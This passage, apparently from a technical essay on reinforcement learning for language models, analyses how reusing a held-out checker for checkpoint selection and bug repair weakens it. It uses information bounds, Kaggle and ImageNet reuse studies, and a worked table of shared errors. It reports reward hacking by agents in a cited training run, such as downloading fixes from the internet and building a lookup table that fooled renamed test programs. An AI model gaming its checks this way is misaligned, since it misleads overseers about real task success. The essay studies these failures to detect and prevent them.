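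The researchers would need to report both how many errors the training checker accepts and what share of them the stricter checker rejects. The share alone could be misleading, because if training removes 90 of 100 errors, the remaining ten may be the ones the stricter checker always missed. Runs that hold the stricter checker out of training would show how much the share falls anyway. Suppose the stricter checker catches 90% of accepted errors before training, 75% after training without it, and 10% after training with it. Training on it would then account for the drop from 75% to 10%, and the number of remaining errors would show whether that drop mattered.

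## How much choosing checkpoints and fixing bugs weakens a held-out checker

A checker that isn't used in the reward can still influence training if developers use its results to stop a run, choose a checkpoint, fix the training checker, or reuse the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) of the run that scored best on it. How much this weakens the held-out checker depends partly on how much information from it each decision uses.

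Acting on the scores can still be worthwhile, because choosing a checkpoint can limit the damage from a bad reward, but it can't replace what the policy would have learned from a better one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, keeping the best checkpoint from the weak judge's run would have avoided the later decline. That checkpoint scored 0.293 on HealthBench, compared with 0.316 for the policy trained with the strong judge.

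Selection can also shape later training. *RHyVE* (2026) describes a way to choose among reward functions proposed by a language model. The method copies the learner several times at one checkpoint, trains each copy briefly with a different reward function, and compares the copies on a common test. If a held-out checker supplied that test, its verdicts would help determine which reward function the policy trained on next.

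### Five bits and 128,000 verdicts

Choosing one of 32 checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of information from the held-out checker. If the same checker supplied the reward for 500 steps with 256 responses each, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, training would use 128,000 verdicts, each carrying up to one bit.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how the risk of a misleading test score can grow with the number of bits of feedback from the test set. Suppose that any policy chosen without this feedback has a probability of at most $\beta$ of getting a misleading score. With $k$ bits of feedback there are at most $2^k$ possible choices, so the probability that the chosen policy's score is misleading is at most $2^k\beta$. Five bits raise the bound to $32\beta$. With 128,000 bits, the bound exceeds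 1 for any realistic $\beta$, so it guarantees nothing.

The same reasoning can apply to a checker whose mistakes the developer doesn't know. If each of 32 checkpoints has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploiting a mistake that only the held-out checker makes, the chosen one has at most a 3.2% chance of exploiting it. But if the training checker makes the same mistake, training may already have taught every checkpoint to exploit it. The initial risk is then close to 1, and limiting the feedback doesn't help.

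The bit count also leaves out how the information is used. A reward acts on individual responses and can gradually build new behaviour, whereas choosing a checkpoint only selects from policies that already exist. The figure of 128,000 is an upper limit, because verdicts have no effect when every response in a group gets the same one. The figure of five bits assumes that the developer uses the scores only to pick the winning checkpoint. A developer who studies all 32 scores before planning the next run could receive up to 319 bits, because each score on 1,000 problems can take 1,001 values.

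### The error from choosing the best of 32

For checkpoints that don't depend on the test problems, a standard result called the union bound limits the error from choosing the best score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it in this form for $k$ fixed candidates and $n$ randomly drawn problems:

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Here a score is "off" if it differs from the rate at which the checker would accept that policy's answers over all problems of the same kind. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives

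$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 problems, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.3 percentage points for one checkpoint and 6.0 points for 32. The 6.0-point figure holds for all 32 scores at once, so it also covers the highest. Because $\varepsilon$ grows with the square root of a logarithm, even 32,000 fixed candidates would raise it only to 8.4 points.

The usual error is smaller. If all 32 checkpoints had a true acceptance rate of 60% and their sampling errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.2 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same run tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which reduces the error further. The calculation holds only for problems the policy hasn't trained on, because training on them would make the checkpoints depend on them.

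Adaptive choice breaks the assumption that the candidates are fixed in advance. Suppose the developer picks the best of 32 checkpoints, uses it to set the hyperparameters for another run, and repeats this for ten rounds on the same 1,000 problems. A lucky score in the first round then affects which policies exist in the second. If the developer uses only which checkpoint won each round, the process could have produced about $2^{50}$ policies, and the bound rises to about 14 points. If the developer instead uses all 32 exact scores, the bound is already about 34 points in the second round.

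### How reuse can spoil a test set

Dwork and colleagues showed the effect with simulated data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data. The analyst had used the held-out set to make a yes-or-no decision about each attribute, which could reveal up to 10,000 bits of information about that set.

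Their remedy, Thresholdout, reveals less about the held-out set. When the training and held-out results are close, it returns the training result. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the simulation, this prevented the false discovery. The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

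A developer could monitor the checker gap in a similar way, using an alarm that sounds only when the gap exceeds a limit. Fifty checks with at most two alarms have 1,276 possible outcomes, or just over 10 bits, compared with 50 bits for fifty unrestricted yes-or-no answers. But the developer would no longer see a gradual rise in the gap, which can be an early sign of exploitation.

Blum and Hardt studied competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

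They produced that growth by submitting random guesses for a set of yes-or-no labels, keeping the guesses that scored better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combined guess scored well on the 4,000 labels the leaderboard used but no better than chance on 8,000 others. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems resembles this attack more than checkpoint selection does, because it also samples many variations and reinforces those that score well. The Ladder made the attack much less effective, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that still allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

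### What happened to real test sets

Heavy reuse of real test sets has caused much less overfitting than these simulations would suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions. Teams saw their scores on a public part of the test set during each competition, while a private part determined the final ranking. Even among the best submissions, overfitting usually accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy, although some competitions had tens of thousands of submissions.

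The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or public and private parts that differed systematically. One competition's public part contained only 90 examples, and another competition had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Huang and colleagues' GPT-4o monitor used 1,000 problems per checkpoint. That may be too few if developers repeatedly select checkpoints using the same problems, but they can draw new ones each time.

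More recent findings are broadly similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which looks back at 15 years of competitions, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes a study in which results often worsened between validation and test data, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. The number of optimization steps didn't predict how much worse they got.

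Deliberately tuning a model to a public score can still hurt its private result. In a competition to detect signals of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), it led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. Blum and Hardt's explanation for why this is uncommon is that analysts who act only when a new model is clearly better than the last already behave much like the Ladder.

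Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied the effect of reusing test sets by building new ones for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

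Later gains didn't shrink on the new images, as they should have if researchers had been fitting their models to the old ones, so Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a difference in the images. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, varying only how often annotators had to agree that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest versions. Their results don't exclude a loss from reuse that affects all models equally, but they show that a small change in how people build a test can matter more than years of reuse.

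### More problems don't correct a wrong grading rule

The comparison with test sets covers only part of the risk to a held-out checker. A fresh test set protects against a policy that does well on particular problems by luck or memorization. A held-out checker is supposed to protect against a wrong rule for grading, and it may have wrong rules of its own. With $a_H$ and $b_H$ again standing for the shares of responses that it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects,

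$$\text{held-out score} - \text{true accuracy} = \text{sampling error} + a_H - b_H$$

Adding problems reduces the sampling error but not the checker's own error rate. For a single checkpoint, the bound on sampling error falls from 4.3 points with 1,000 problems to 0.43 with 100,000. But if the checker wrongly accepts 2% of all responses and rejects no correct ones, the score stays 2 points too high on average. New problems also would not stop the tolerance-based checker in Xin's audit from accepting answers that are off by one when the reference answer is a large number.

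The public and private parts of a Kaggle test set normally get their labels in the same way, so a systematic labelling error would raise or lower both scores together, and Roelofs and colleagues' comparison could not detect it. Recht and colleagues' experiment is closer to the case of two checkers, because they rebuilt the labelling procedure as well as the test. The stable ranking they found is encouraging, but two checkers may rank policies differently if training has taught some of those policies to exploit one checker.

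Suppose 31 of 32 checkpoints answer 60% of problems correctly, and the held-out checker accepts none of their wrong answers. The other checkpoint answers only 57% correctly, but the checker accepts its wrong answers to another 6%. It scores 63%, so the developer chooses it, and testing on a million problems would only make that choice more certain. Choosing one of 32 checkpoints uses at most five bits of information from the checker, which in this case is enough to select the worst one.

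A checkpoint whose wrong answers pass the held-out checker is most likely to appear when both checkers accept the same mistake, because training then rewards it. Mistakes that only the held-out checker accepts should be rarer, because the reward doesn't favour them. Selecting checkpoints with the held-out checker therefore does little harm if the two checkers fail independently, but it can make matters worse if they share errors that become more common during training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for discarding runs that fail a test, which likewise depends on misaligned models usually failing it.

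### Repairing the training checker

Fixing bugs, unlike choosing checkpoints, changes the reward. Developers use the held-out checker to find suspicious responses, decide which are wrong, and correct the training checker's rule that accepted them. The held-out checker itself stays outside the reward. For example, if it rejects 12346 when the reference answer is 12345, developers can tighten the training checker's tolerance for whole numbers without adopting the held-out checker's other rules.

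This has two advantages over using the stricter checker as a gate. Developers review each disagreement before changing anything, so they can keep the stricter checker's false negatives out of the reward. They can also keep monitoring disagreements between the reward and the stricter checker, which a gate would remove, and a new kind of disagreement can still reveal another loophole. The disadvantage is the delay before each fix.

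The review makes the disagreement informative. Moya and colleagues describe an audit as ruling out every grading rule that conflicts with its result. If a person establishes that 12346 is wrong, the developer can rule out that the problem asked for an estimate. A rejection by the stricter checker alone doesn't establish this, and a pattern of failures doesn't show which side is at fault. Zhang warns that when programs from every training run fail the extra tests, the tests may look broken, but five runs can also share the same mistaken convention.

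Developers can search for more cases where checkers disagree. The fuzzer in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* kept mathematics cases that a careless checker accepted and a strict one rejected, then altered them further. After one round, the share of cases that divided the checkers this way rose from 51% to 100%. Repairs also need testing. In the same study, adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining wrong acceptances.

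Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe repair on a much larger scale in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents on tasks from 147 environments, many of them involving software. Every one to three days, they checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious actions and scores. They also reconstructed what the model did in the three best sessions in each environment. Over the run, they made 305 fixes to 114 environments to address crashes and broken tasks as well as reward hacking.

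Closing one loophole often led agents to another. In one set of programming tasks, agents had found the solution in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Another task asked agents to build a C compiler. To catch memorized outputs, the environment renamed variables and changed the spacing in its test programs. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Further alterations made the table fail on 98.6% of programs, but Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every build.

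They conclude that a repair should enforce the property the task requires instead of blocking one known trick. In mathematics, rejecting the phrase "Thought process:" still lets other phrases fool a judge, but requiring a numerical answer equal to the reference blocks them all. Stricter requirements can also reject legitimate work. In 23 environments, the researchers had to fix problems such as checks that blocked valid programs or output limits that hid results.

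### When only shared errors remain

Repeated repair makes the training checker more like the held-out one. *Reward Engine* (2026) automates a version of this process. It generates responses that should pass, responses that should fail, and near misses, and language-model judges label them without seeing the reward function's verdicts. A repair must not change any verdict on which the reward function and the judges already agreed. This stops a new fix from undoing an old one, but it also preserves any mistake that the reward function and the judges share.

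The table illustrates the effect on a held-out checker. Out of 1,000 responses, the training checker accepts 600 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the held-out checker rejects 80 of those wrong answers. Each round of repair removes half of the errors the checkers disagree on. For simplicity, neither checker rejects a correct answer, and the policy doesn't replace the removed errors with new ones.

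| Rounds of repair | Errors only the training checker accepts | Errors both checkers accept | Share of accepted errors the held-out checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

After three rounds, the repairs have cut the total number of accepted errors from 100 to 30. But the checker gap has fallen from 8 points to 1, which overstates the improvement. The held-out checker now misses two thirds of the remaining errors, although its verdicts never entered the reward and its rules haven't changed. If the policy learns to make the shared errors more often, as could happen once the other loopholes close, the total will rise while the gap stays small.

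Developers can use one set of problems to find disagreements and another to measure the gap after a repair. The second set shows whether the repair works beyond the examples that prompted it, but finding errors the checkers share still requires auditing responses that both accept. After three rounds in the example, 20 of the 620 responses accepted by both are wrong, so auditing 100 of them would uncover about three errors. Correcting both the held-out checker and the training checker would then keep those errors from going unnoticed in later runs.
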